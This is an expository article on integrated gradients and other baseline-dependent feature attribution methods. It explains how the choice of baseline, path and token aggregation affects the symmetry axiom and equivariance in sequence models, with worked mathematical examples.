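# Symmetry axioms for feature attribution, and how the choice of baseline can break them in sequence models

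## Attribution, baselines and integrated gradients

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a reading in a patient's record, a number for how much it contributed to that output. Developers use these numbers to debug models, and a doctor can use them to check which region of a scan an image model's diagnosis rests on. There are no known correct attributions for a large neural network, so researchers have often judged attribution methods by axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable division of credit should meet. The symmetry axiom requires equal numbers for two features that play the same role in the model. In a text or a time series, whether two such features receive equal numbers can depend on the baseline, a reference input that the user must choose before calculating the attributions.

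### Why an attribution needs a baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat a network as a function $F$ that takes $n$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and returns one, such as the probability of a particular label. They compare $x$ with a second complete input $x'$, called the baseline. An attribution assigns each input $x_i$ a number, which is its share of $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in output from the baseline to the actual input.

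Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by the way people assign blame. Someone who blames a fall on the ice is comparing the icy pavement with a dry one. A cause can't be removed directly from a network's input, because every input slot must hold some value, so another value must stand in for absence. For object recognition, they use a black image. They advise developers to check that the output at the baseline is close to zero, since the attributions then divide up $F(x)$ itself, and they want the baseline to carry no signal of its own.

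The choice of baseline can also depend on what the user wants to know. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes an applicant who was refused a loan, for whom the most useful explanation is about things they can change. If the baseline contains the applicant's own age, age gets no share of the attribution because it is the same in the baseline and the input.

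### Integrated gradients

For a linear model, $F(x) = \sum_i b_i x_i$, the division is obvious. Input $i$ gets $b_i (x_i - x_i')$, its coefficient times its displacement from the baseline. A neural network has no fixed coefficients, and the nearest substitute is the gradient, whose entries $\partial F / \partial x_i$ give the rate at which the output changes when input $i$ changes and the others stay fixed.

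A derivative at one point may be a poor guide to how a function changed over a whole interval. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, illustrate this with a firm's spending on a foreign good, which is the product of amount, price and exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each derivative at the final values by the change in its variable gives shares of 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. The shares can also be too small. Sundararajan and colleagues take a network with one input whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. With baseline 0 and input 2, the output has changed by 1, but the derivative at the input is zero, so the share would be zero too.

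Integrated gradients (IG), the method they proposed, averages the derivative over the whole way from baseline to input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves along the straight line from baseline to input. The integral is the average partial derivative on that line, and the factor in front is the displacement. In the network with the flat top, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the displacement of 2 gives a share of 1, which is the full change in the output.

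The straight line is only one route. Let $\gamma(t)$ be any smooth path with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The path method for $\gamma$ gives input $i$ the attribution

$$A_i^{\gamma}(x, x') = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}(t)\, dt$$

On the straight line, $d\gamma_i/dt$ is the constant $x_i - x_i'$, and moving it outside the integral gives IG. The partial derivatives of $F$ must exist at almost every point of the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives a simple case where they don't. For $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the two arguments are equal along the whole line, so the partial derivatives exist nowhere on it and IG is undefined.

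In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') \approx (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

The program places $m$ evenly spaced points on the line and computes the gradient at each. For each input, it then averages the results and multiplies by the displacement. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000 because it was strongly nonlinear. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with $F(x) - F(x')$ and taking more steps if the two disagree.

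### Four properties, and where the method came from

That check works because IG satisfies completeness, which means the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Along the line, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\, \partial F / \partial x_i$. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in output, and integrating it term by term gives the sum of the attributions.

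Three further properties recur in the literature. Dummy, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b), requires zero attribution for any input on which $F$ does not depend. Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum $aF + bG$ of two models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Implementation invariance requires two networks with the same output for every possible input to get the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn verify all four properties for IG in a few lines, and their argument does not depend on the path being straight. The four properties therefore do not determine the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues used symmetry to choose one.

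The formula is much older than deep learning. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a theory from which economists derived a rule for splitting the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. The rule increases all demands from zero in fixed proportion and charges each participant their demand times the average marginal cost along the way. In 2011 Sun and Sundararajan adapted it to attribution by letting the variables start from any values and the function fall as well as rise. A share can then be negative, which makes little sense for a bill but often does for a contribution. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues replaced the cost function with a network and the starting values with a baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the Aumann-Shapley charge with a reference point and the IG attribution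 are the same integral.

### Baseline Shapley and occlusion

For comparison, two other methods use a baseline but no gradients. Both run the model with some inputs at their actual values and the rest at their baseline values. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values.

The baseline Shapley value, which Sundararajan and Najmi named and analysed, starts with everything at baseline and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time. Each switch changes the output by some amount, the marginal contribution of that input. The amount depends on what else is already switched, so the method averages over all $n!$ orders. Grouping the orders by the set $S$ of inputs that come before $i$ gives

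$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\, \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

These shares also satisfy completeness, since in every order the switches together change the output from $F(x')$ to $F(x)$. But calculating the shares exactly requires evaluating $F$ on $2^n$ mixtures, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs.

IG is closely related to the baseline Shapley value, which switches each input from its baseline to its actual value in a single step and averages over the possible orders. If each input's change is instead split into many small steps, and the average is taken over random orders of all the steps, the paths concentrate around the straight line from baseline to input, and for smooth functions the attributions approach those of IG. With single-step switches, the two methods can differ. For $F = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, with baseline (0,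 0) and input (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi report IG attributions of 180 and 36, which are in the same ratio as the inputs, and baseline Shapley values of 170 and 46. The value of 170 is the average of the 125 added by switching $x_1$ first and the 215 added by switching it second.

Occlusion takes less computation and is cruder. It scores an input by the change in output when only that input is reset to its baseline value, $F(x)$ minus $F$ of the altered input. This is just one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages, the one in which the input is switched last. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) replaces the input with zero. Setting an input to zero implicitly defines a baseline, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) points out. Occlusion is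 still used for large language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes it among the techniques it evaluates, masking or replacing tokens and recording the change in a score such as the log-probability of a generated word.

### A worked example

Sarpong and Commey use the simplest function in which two inputs interact, $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output goes from 0 to 1, which leaves a change of 1 to divide between the two inputs.

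The straight line consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ on the line. Its average as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1 is 1/2, and the displacement is 1, so $x_1$ gets 1/2. The same calculation with the variables swapped gives $x_2$ 1/2 as well, and the shares sum to 1, as completeness requires. The step-by-step sum with $m$ steps gives each input $(m+1)/(2m)$, which is 0.525 for 20 steps and about 0.502 for 300. With 20 steps, the total is therefore 1.05, which is 5% too high.

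A different path changes the division. Along $\gamma(t) = (t, t^2)$, where $x_2$ is smaller than $x_1$ between the endpoints, $x_1$ gets $\int_0^1 t^2\, dt = 1/3$ and $x_2$ gets $\int_0^1 t \cdot 2t\, dt = 2/3$, which still sum to 1.

The baseline Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can switch from zero to their actual values. The first input to switch adds nothing, because the other is still zero, and the second adds 1. Each input is second in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. IG also gives each input 1/2, and Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two rules agree on every multilinear function, that is, every sum of products in which no variable appears squared or to a higher power. Occlusion gives each input a score of 1, since setting either back to zero makes the product zero. These scores add up to 2, but the output changes by only 1, so occlusion does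 not satisfy completeness.

The baseline matters as much as the method. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), IG gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid answers to different comparison questions.

### From numbers to words

A text model does not receive words as single numbers. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, the token's embedding. A text of $T$ tokens with $D$ coordinates each therefore enters the model as $T \times D$ numbers, and IG gives an attribution to every one of them. Nobody wants to read these singly. The usual practice, in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019), and again in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021), is to add up the attributions over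 the coordinates of each token. With $e_t$ for the embedding at position $t$ and $b_t$ for the baseline vector there, the token's score is

$$A_t = \sum_{d=1}^{D} (e_{t,d} - b_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{t,d}}\, d\alpha$$

with the derivative taken along the line from the baseline text to the actual one. The baseline vector is commonly all zeros or the embedding of a special mask or padding token, the three options that *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists. *LIG* (2026) writes its scores as the same kind of sum over coordinates, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has the equivalent dot product of displacement and gradient.

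Summing a token's attributions across coordinates preserves completeness, since the token scores still add up to the change in output. But attributions with opposite signs cancel, so a token with 0.4 on one coordinate and −0.3 on another gets a score of 0.1. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) instead takes the length of the vector, which would be 0.5 here. This discards the sign, and the scores no longer have to add up to the change in output.

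The same work is sceptical of IG for large language models in general. In its example, with an all-zero baseline, early tokens received disproportionately large scores and the word that decided the answer hardly stood out. It traces this to the part of the line near the baseline, where the inputs resemble nothing in the training data and the gradients are large. This is stronger evidence against the zero baseline than against the formula. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses the mask embedding as its baseline because that vector appeared constantly during its model's training. IG remains a standard choice for scoring tokens, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

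A model might score the review "good food and good service" by adding up the five word vectors and computing its output from the total. Because a sum is the same in any order, the output doesn't depend on word position. The two copies of "good" have the same embedding, so swapping them leaves the input unchanged. Yet IG can return 0.5 for the first "good" and 0.1 for the second, even when the formula is applied correctly and completeness is satisfied. A reader would conclude from these scores that the first "good" carries more weight, even though the model has no information about word order.

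## What the symmetry axiom requires

The symmetry axiom requires equal scores for the two copies of "good" only if the baseline, as well as the model and the input, meets the axiom's conditions. If the baseline does not, a method can score the copies differently and still satisfy the axiom.

### The definition

Sundararajan and colleagues call two input variables symmetric if swapping their values never changes the model's output. They call an attribution method symmetry-preserving if symmetric variables get equal attributions whenever the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For variables $i$ and $j$, the definition has three premises:

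1. $F(\dots, a, \dots, b, \dots) = F(\dots, b, \dots, a, \dots)$ for all values $a$ and $b$ in places $i$ and $j$, and for all values of the other inputs.
2. $x_i = x_j$.
3. $x'_i = x'_j$.

If all three conditions hold, the method must give $A_i = A_j$. The example in the 2017 paper is a logistic model, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2 + \dots)$, with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ in the input and $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ in the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi call the axiom "a natural requirement with obvious justification". Their version also requires the two features to have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, as does the version in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022).

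Some methods fail the axiom. For $F = x_1 x_2 x_3$, with every input at 1 and every baseline value at 0, a method that always switches the variables on in the order 1, 2, 3 gives them 0, 0 and 1, because the product stays at zero until the last switch. The shares add up to the change in output, but three interchangeable variables get different amounts. Sundararajan and Najmi use a fixed order of this kind to refute an earlier claim that symmetry follows from the other Shapley axioms. They also find that Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to a network one layer at a time, fails the axiom. If the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first and then by $x_3$, Deep SHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network starts with $x_2 x_3$, the larger share goes to $x_1$.

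### When a premise fails

The symmetry axiom applies only if swapping two variables leaves the output unchanged for all values, including values that real inputs never take. For example, let $F = x_1^2 x_2$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). If both variables can only be 0 or 1, the output is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so swapping them makes no difference. But $F(2, 1) = 4$ and $F(1, 2) = 2$, so the variables are not symmetric and the axiom allows them to receive different attributions. IG gives them 2/3 and 1/3, because the straight line from baseline to input passes through points such as (0.5, 0.5), where the output responds more strongly to $x_1$. The same applies to text, since the line from a baseline to a sentence runs between the vectors of real words. Swapping words in real sentences can therefore show that a model lacks the symmetry, but not that it has it.

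If the input values differ, the axiom allows very different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is the smaller value, so IG attributes the whole change of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. Baseline Shapley attributes 1/2 to each, as it did for the product, because the minimum also stays at zero until both variables have switched to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

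IG can give two features different attributions when only their baseline values differ. For $F = x_1 x_2$ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0.5), the model is symmetric and the inputs are equal, but IG gives 0.75 to $x_1$ and 0.25 to $x_2$. This does not violate the axiom, which also requires the baseline values to be equal.

Nor does the axiom determine how unequal the shares should be in such a case. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, construct a path that is straight when the two variables agree at both ends and bends when they don't. Between the baseline (0, 0.5) and the input (1, 1), their path is

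$$\gamma(t) = \Big(t + \tfrac14 t(t-1),\ \ \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 t + \tfrac14 t(t-1)\Big)$$

and the shares come to about 0.73 and 0.27. By the 2017 definition this method preserves symmetry just as IG does. Lerma and Lucas admit that the path is artificial and see no reason to use it in place of the straight line. Still, anyone who wants to defend or attack the division into 0.75 and 0.25 needs an argument from outside the axiom.

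### Equal roles in a game

The axiom has an older relative in Lloyd Shapley's theory of cooperative games, where $v(S)$ is the amount that a group of players $S$ can earn together. In the form that *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives,

$$\text{if } v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\}) \text{ for every } S \text{ containing neither } i \text{ nor } j, \text{ then } \phi_i = \phi_j$$

Subtracting $v(S)$ from both sides of the condition leaves each player's marginal contribution, so the axiom requires that two players who always add the same amount get the same share. For machine learning, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) interprets this as equal attribution for features that are "identically informative" of the prediction.

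The condition concerns $v$, however, and a user wants to know about $F$. Sundararajan and Najmi stress that these are two different functions, and that a property of the model need not carry over to the game. In the baseline Shapley value, the inputs outside $S$ are at their baseline values, so the baseline is part of the game. Feng and colleagues write out the two-variable case, in which the share of $x_1$ is

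$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[F(x_1, x_2) - F(x_1', x_2)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(x_1, x_2') - F(x_1', x_2')\big]$$

For the product with baseline (0, 0.5), $x_1$ alone has value $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and $x_2$ alone has value $0 \times 1 = 0$. The variables are symmetric in the model but not as players in the game, so their unequal baseline Shapley values, 0.75 and 0.25, don't violate Shapley's symmetry axiom.

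Suppose instead that both variables have the value $a$ in the input and $b$ in the baseline. Then $v(S \cup \{i\})$ is the output with $a$ in place $i$ and $b$ in place $j$, while $v(S \cup \{j\})$ is the output with the two exchanged. In a symmetric model these outputs are equal for every $S$, so the players are interchangeable and Shapley's axiom gives them equal shares. The baseline Shapley value is therefore symmetry-preserving. The argument uses the symmetry of the model, the equality of the two input values and the equality of the two baseline values.

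Players can also be interchangeable in the game when the variables are not interchangeable in the function. In the game for $x_1^2 x_2$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), either variable alone gives 0 and the two together give 1, so each is attributed 1/2, whereas IG gave 2/3 and 1/3. The game uses the function's values only at the four corners of the square, where the function is symmetric.

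Other Shapley methods replace missing inputs with random values instead of a single baseline, and they can also give different shares to symmetric variables with equal values. Sundararajan and Najmi take $F = x_1 + x_2$ with input (2, 2). Each variable is independently either 1 or 2, and the probability of a 2 is $p$ for the first and $q$ for the second. The shares are $1 - p$ and $1 - q$, so with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$ they are 0.1 and 0.9. The distribution has the same effect as an unequal baseline because the first variable is usually 2 anyway, so finding it at 2 adds little.

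The gap can also produce misleading equal attributions. In a linear model of diabetes progression, Sundararajan and Najmi defined $v(S)$ as the average output over the training patients who match the given patient on the features in $S$. They report that a tiny amount of noise in the data gives all ten features identical attributions, including body mass index, which has the largest coefficient, and sex, which the model does not use. When every measurement is unique, any single feature identifies the patient, so $v(S)$ equals the model's output for that patient as soon as $S$ contains one feature.

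### Rearranging the whole input

The symmetry axiom compares two numbers within one explanation. A different literature compares the explanations of two inputs, one of which is a rearrangement of the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, start from a set of rearrangements $g$, such as all reorderings of a list or all shifts of a signal in time. A model is invariant if its output never changes under them, and an explanation $e$ is equivariant if its scores move with the inputs:

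$$F(gx) = F(x), \qquad e(gx) = g\,e(x), \qquad \text{for every } g \text{ and every } x$$

Their example is an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. If a model detects an abnormal heartbeat wherever it occurs, shifting the recording by ten time steps should shift the highlighted region by ten steps.

A swap connects the two ideas. Let $g$ exchange places $i$ and $j$, and suppose that $x_i = x_j$. Exchanging two equal values changes nothing, so $gx = x$. Equivariance then gives

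$$e(x) = e(gx) = g\,e(x)$$

The list of scores must itself be unchanged when entries $i$ and $j$ trade places, and so $e_i(x) = e_j(x)$.

This derivation does not involve the baseline, so equivariance is the more demanding condition. In the product example with baseline (0, 0.5), swapping the features leaves the input (1, 1) unchanged, but IG gives them scores of 0.75 and 0.25. IG with that baseline therefore fails equivariance even though it satisfies the symmetry axiom. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that IG is equivariant for an invariant model if the rearrangements also leave the baseline unchanged.

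Unlike the symmetry axiom, equivariance also constrains attributions when the inputs are unequal. For the minimum of two variables with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives the first variable a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. An equivariant method that gives these scores must give 0 and 1 for the input (3, 1).

### Whole tokens and single coordinates

The 2017 definition concerns inputs that are single numbers, but a token enters a text model as a vector. Two positions can swap their whole vectors or just one coordinate. The review model's output stays the same in both cases, because the model adds the vectors coordinate by coordinate. For many models that ignore word order, the output stays the same only when whole vectors are swapped.

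The function $F = a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2$ takes two tokens with two coordinates each, $(a_1, b_1)$ and $(a_2, b_2)$. For the tokens (1, 2) and (3, 4), the output is $2 + 12 = 14$, and exchanging the tokens leaves it at 14. Exchanging only the first coordinates produces (3, 2) and (1, 4), and the output falls to $6 + 4 = 10$. No coordinate of one token is symmetric with a coordinate of the other. Taken literally, the 2017 definition therefore does not require two identical tokens to receive equal scores, even though exchanging whole tokens never changes the output.

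The natural fix is to state the premises for positions. Two positions are symmetric if exchanging their whole vectors never changes the output, and their token scores must be equal if their embeddings are equal and their baseline vectors are equal. Crabbé and van der Schaar's framework already has this form, since it assigns a vector to each position and rearranges a sequence by moving whole vectors. The swap argument still works when $g$ exchanges all the coordinates of the two tokens together. It gives equal attributions in each coordinate, and hence equal totals. The full vectors must be equal, though, so the axiom doesn't apply to two positions whose baseline vectors differ in even one coordinate out of several hundred.

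### Which sequence models have exact symmetries

A bag-of-words model counts how often each word occurs and computes its output from the counts, as in $F = g\big(\sum_t \mathrm{onehot}(x_t)\big)$, where the one-hot vector has a 1 in the entry for the word at position $t$ and 0 elsewhere. Reordering the words doesn't change the sum, so any two positions are symmetric. A model with this symmetry can still be useful. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained one on film reviews of up to 128 tokens, and it correctly classified 86% of the test reviews as positive or negative. A Deep Set has the same symmetry but is more flexible. It processes each element with the same network and then pools the results, for example by adding them or taking the maximum, so it can combine the coordinates of each element in complicated ways without depending on the order of the elements. Crabbé and van der Schaar use one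 to classify objects from clouds of 1,000 points.

Self-attention, the central operation of the transformer, has a related property. It computes a new vector for each position as a weighted average over all positions:

$$h_t = \sum_s w_{ts}\, V e_s, \qquad w_{ts} = \frac{\exp\big((Q e_t) \cdot (K e_s)\big)}{\sum_r \exp\big((Q e_t) \cdot (K e_r)\big)}$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the same at every position, and the formula does not depend on a token's position. Swapping two tokens therefore swaps their new vectors and leaves the others unchanged. This holds through any number of layers, and if the model finally averages over positions, its output does not depend on token order. Crabbé and van der Schaar for this reason list the transformer among the architectures with permutation symmetry.

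Most transformers also receive information about position, often as a vector $p_t$ added to each embedding, and then the axiom no longer applies to a repeated word. If the attributions are for the word embeddings alone, exchanging two of them can change the output, because the position vectors stay in place. If the attributions are for the sums $e_t + p_t$, the rest of the model is still symmetric, but the two copies of the word have different input vectors.

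Convolutional networks for time series can be symmetric under shifts. Crabbé and van der Schaar's electrocardiogram model applies the same filters at each of 187 time steps, wraps around from the end of the recording to its start, and averages over all the steps, so its output is the same for every circular shift of the recording. They note that replacing the average with a layer with separate weights for each time step destroys this invariance.

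A shift moves every reading at once, so this symmetry does not make any two time steps interchangeable. A toy version with three steps is

$$F = x_1 x_2^2 + x_2 x_3^2 + x_3 x_1^2$$

which combines each reading with the next one and wraps around. For the series (1, 1, 2) and a baseline of zeros, IG gives about 1.67, 2 and 3.33. The two readings of 1 get different scores although the baseline is uniform, and rightly so, since one of them comes before a 1 and the other before a 2. Equal scores follow only when some shift leaves the whole series as it was. In a four-step version of the model, the series (1, 2, 1, 2) is unchanged by a shift of two steps, so an equivariant method must score its two 1s equally.

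Language models that generate text are usually causal decoders, in which each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The restriction alone is enough to make the order matter, even without position vectors. Suppose that every position simply averages what it can attend to, and that the prediction comes from the last of three tokens. After one layer, the three positions hold

$$h_1 = e_1, \qquad h_2 = \tfrac12(e_1 + e_2), \qquad h_3 = \tfrac13(e_1 + e_2 + e_3)$$

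At this point the last position still weights all three tokens equally. But in a second layer it averages $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and the result is

$$\tfrac{11}{18}\, e_1 + \tfrac{5}{18}\, e_2 + \tfrac{2}{18}\, e_3$$

The first token has the largest weight because it is included in the average at every later position. If all three tokens are the same word and the baseline is zero everywhere, IG divides the output in the ratio 11 : 5 : 2, and these unequal scores describe the model correctly. Training might bring a decoder close to ignoring the order of certain words, but the axiom requires exact equality for all values, which the architecture does not guarantee. Unequal scores for a repeated word in such a model are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of a problem with the baseline.

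## When integrated gradients preserves symmetry

When a model treats two inputs as interchangeable, IG gives them equal attributions under the axiom's conditions, because two coordinates that are equal at both ends of a straight line are equal all along it. The exceptions are functions such as the maximum, which lack derivatives at the points where the proof uses them.

### The proof

Let $i$ and $j$ be symmetric variables of $F$, both with the value $a$ in the input and the value $b$ in the baseline.

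1. At the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, coordinate $i$ is $b + \alpha(a - b)$, and so is coordinate $j$. The two coordinates are therefore equal at every point of the line.

2. Write $x^*$ for the point $x$ with coordinates $i$ and $j$ exchanged, so that $F(x) = F(x^*)$ for every $x$. Raising coordinate $i$ of $x$ by a small amount changes the output exactly as much as raising coordinate $j$ of $x^*$ by the same amount, because the two new points are again exchanged versions of each other. Hence
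$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}(x^*)$$
On the line, exchanging the two coordinates changes nothing, so $x^* = x$ and the two partial derivatives are equal.

3. IG multiplies the average of each partial derivative by the displacement. The averages are equal by step 2, and both displacements are $a - b$. The attributions are therefore equal.

For $F = x_1 x_2$, the partial derivatives are $x_2$ and $x_1$. They differ at a point such as (0.2, 0.7) but agree wherever $x_1 = x_2$. If $x_1 = x_2$ at both the baseline and the input, the same is true at every point on the IG path.

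The proof relies on the baseline values being equal in both step 1 and the displacements of step 3, so unequal baseline values can change both the average gradients and the displacements that multiply them.

The same proof works for whole tokens at symmetric positions if we replace $x_i$ with coordinate $d$ of one token and $x_j$ with coordinate $d$ of the other.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ points, and symmetry still holds. Each point lies on the line, so the two derivatives are equal there, and so are their sums. In the worked example, the score of $(m+1)/(2m)$ was too high, but it was the same for both variables. Apart from rounding error, using too few steps therefore can't make the scores of two such variables unequal. The same is true for any choice of points on the line. Some methods for text lose this guarantee because they move the intermediate points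 to the vectors of real words.

Because IG preserves symmetry, equal scores can reveal an unintended symmetry in a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, using a baseline with all features set to zero. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The architecture did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features, so any two atoms of the same type, with the same number of bonds of each type, contributed identically to the output.

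### Curved paths between equal endpoints

The path $(t, t^2)$ in the worked example gave the two variables of $x_1 x_2$ shares of 1/3 and 2/3, although both went from 0 to 1. Lerma and Lucas explain such cases with a picture. On any rising curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two shares are

$$A_1 = \int x_2 \, dx_1, \qquad A_2 = \int x_1 \, dx_2$$

With $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, $A_1$ is the area under the curve and $A_2$ is the area above it. Together they fill the unit square, so the shares add up to 1, as completeness requires. The diagonal cuts the square in half, so a curve that stays below the diagonal has less than half of the square under it, and $x_1$ gets the smaller share.

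A curve can also leave the diagonal and still divide the square equally. The S-shaped path $(t,\ 3t^2 - 2t^3)$ lies below the diagonal until $t = 1/2$ and above it afterwards. The area under it is 1/2, so the two features receive equal shares of $x_1 x_2$. Showing that this path does not preserve symmetry requires a different symmetric function.

Lerma and Lucas prove that such a function exists whenever the path is strictly monotonic, meaning that each coordinate either always rises or always falls. Suppose two coordinates of such a path are equal to each other at the start and at the end. The path gives them equal attributions for every function that is symmetric in them, and suitably smooth along the path, if and only if the two coordinates are equal at every point in between. The "if" half follows from the proof above, which does not require the path to be straight.

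For the "only if" half, suppose that the coordinates rise and that they differ at some moment. Take the longest stretch of the path around that moment on which they differ. They are equal at both ends of the stretch, with the common value $p$ where it begins and $q$ where it finishes. The test function multiplies two clamped coordinates:

$$F(x) = c(x_i)\, c(x_j), \qquad c(u) = \min\big(\max(u, p),\, q\big) - p$$

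The function $c$ is 0 up to $p$, rises with slope 1 from $p$ to $q$, and is constant after that. Before the stretch, both coordinates are below $p$, and after it both are above $q$, so $F$ is flat there and neither variable gains attribution. Within the stretch, $F = (x_i - p)(x_j - p)$, and the shares are again the areas under and above a curve, in a square with side $q - p$. The curve stays on one side of the diagonal, so one share is less than half of the square's area and the other is more.

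On the S-shaped path, the first stretch runs from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), so $p = 0$ and $q = 1/2$. The clamped product gives $x_1$ a share of 3/32 and $x_2$ a share of 5/32.

The theorem requires the path to be monotonic. A non-monotonic path could follow the diagonal to (0.5, 0.5), go straight up to (0.5, 1), return to (0.5, 0.5) and continue along the diagonal. The contributions to $x_2$'s attribution on the way up and back down cancel, so the two features still receive equal attributions for every smooth symmetric function, even though the path leaves the diagonal.

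The test functions in the original proofs both contain slips. Sundararajan and colleagues set theirs to 0 if the smaller coordinate is at most $p$, and to $(q - p)^2$ if the larger is at least $q$. Lerma and Lucas pointed out that a point with one coordinate below $p$ and the other above $q$ meets both conditions. The function also jumps where the larger coordinate reaches $q$. Lerma and Lucas's replacement uses the times when the stretch begins and ends instead of the coordinate values $p$ and $q$, and its top value is also wrong, which again causes a jump. Both proofs then compare the two partial derivatives when they should compare areas. The coordinate with the larger derivative doesn't necessarily get the larger share, because each share also depends on how fast its coordinate is moving.

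These errors are in the details of the proof, and the theorem still holds. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published a repaired proof in 2025, in which they clip the product $x_i x_j$ itself between $p^2$ and $q^2$. They build this function from ReLUs, the units $\max(0, z)$ found in most networks, so a real network could compute it.

### Why symmetry does not single out the straight line

The 2017 paper claimed that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Its proof covers only the case where every baseline value is 0 and every input value is 1. In that case, all the variables share the same endpoints, and the clamped product rules out every strictly monotonic path that leaves the diagonal.

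A path method must define a path for every baseline and input, but the symmetry axiom restricts two coordinates only if they have the same baseline value and the same input value. With a baseline of zeros and the input (1, 1, 2), the first two coordinates must move together, but the third can lag behind the straight-line path, as in $(t, t, 2t^2)$. In a sentence of ten different words with a uniform baseline, no two positions have the same input value, so the axiom does not restrict the path.

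The bent path that Lerma and Lucas constructed is one counterexample to the 2017 claim. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give another, for two inputs between 0 and 1, which is easier to calculate with:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i - x_i')\, t^{(x_i - x_i')^2}$$

Each coordinate moves from its baseline value to its input value at a pace set by an exponent, which depends on the difference between those two values. If two coordinates have the same baseline value and the same input value, they have the same exponent and stay equal along the path, so the method preserves symmetry.

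For $F = x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.5), the exponents are 1 and 0.25, and the path is $(t,\ 0.5\, t^{0.25})$. The shares are

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 0.5\, t^{0.25}\, dt = 0.4, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 t \cdot 0.125\, t^{-0.75}\, dt = 0.1$$

IG gives 0.25 to each. Both divisions add up to the change of 0.5. They differ because $x_2$ moves early on the curved path. It has covered half of its distance when $x_1$ has covered only a sixteenth, so most of the product's growth comes later, while $x_1$ is rising and $x_2$ is already close to its final value.

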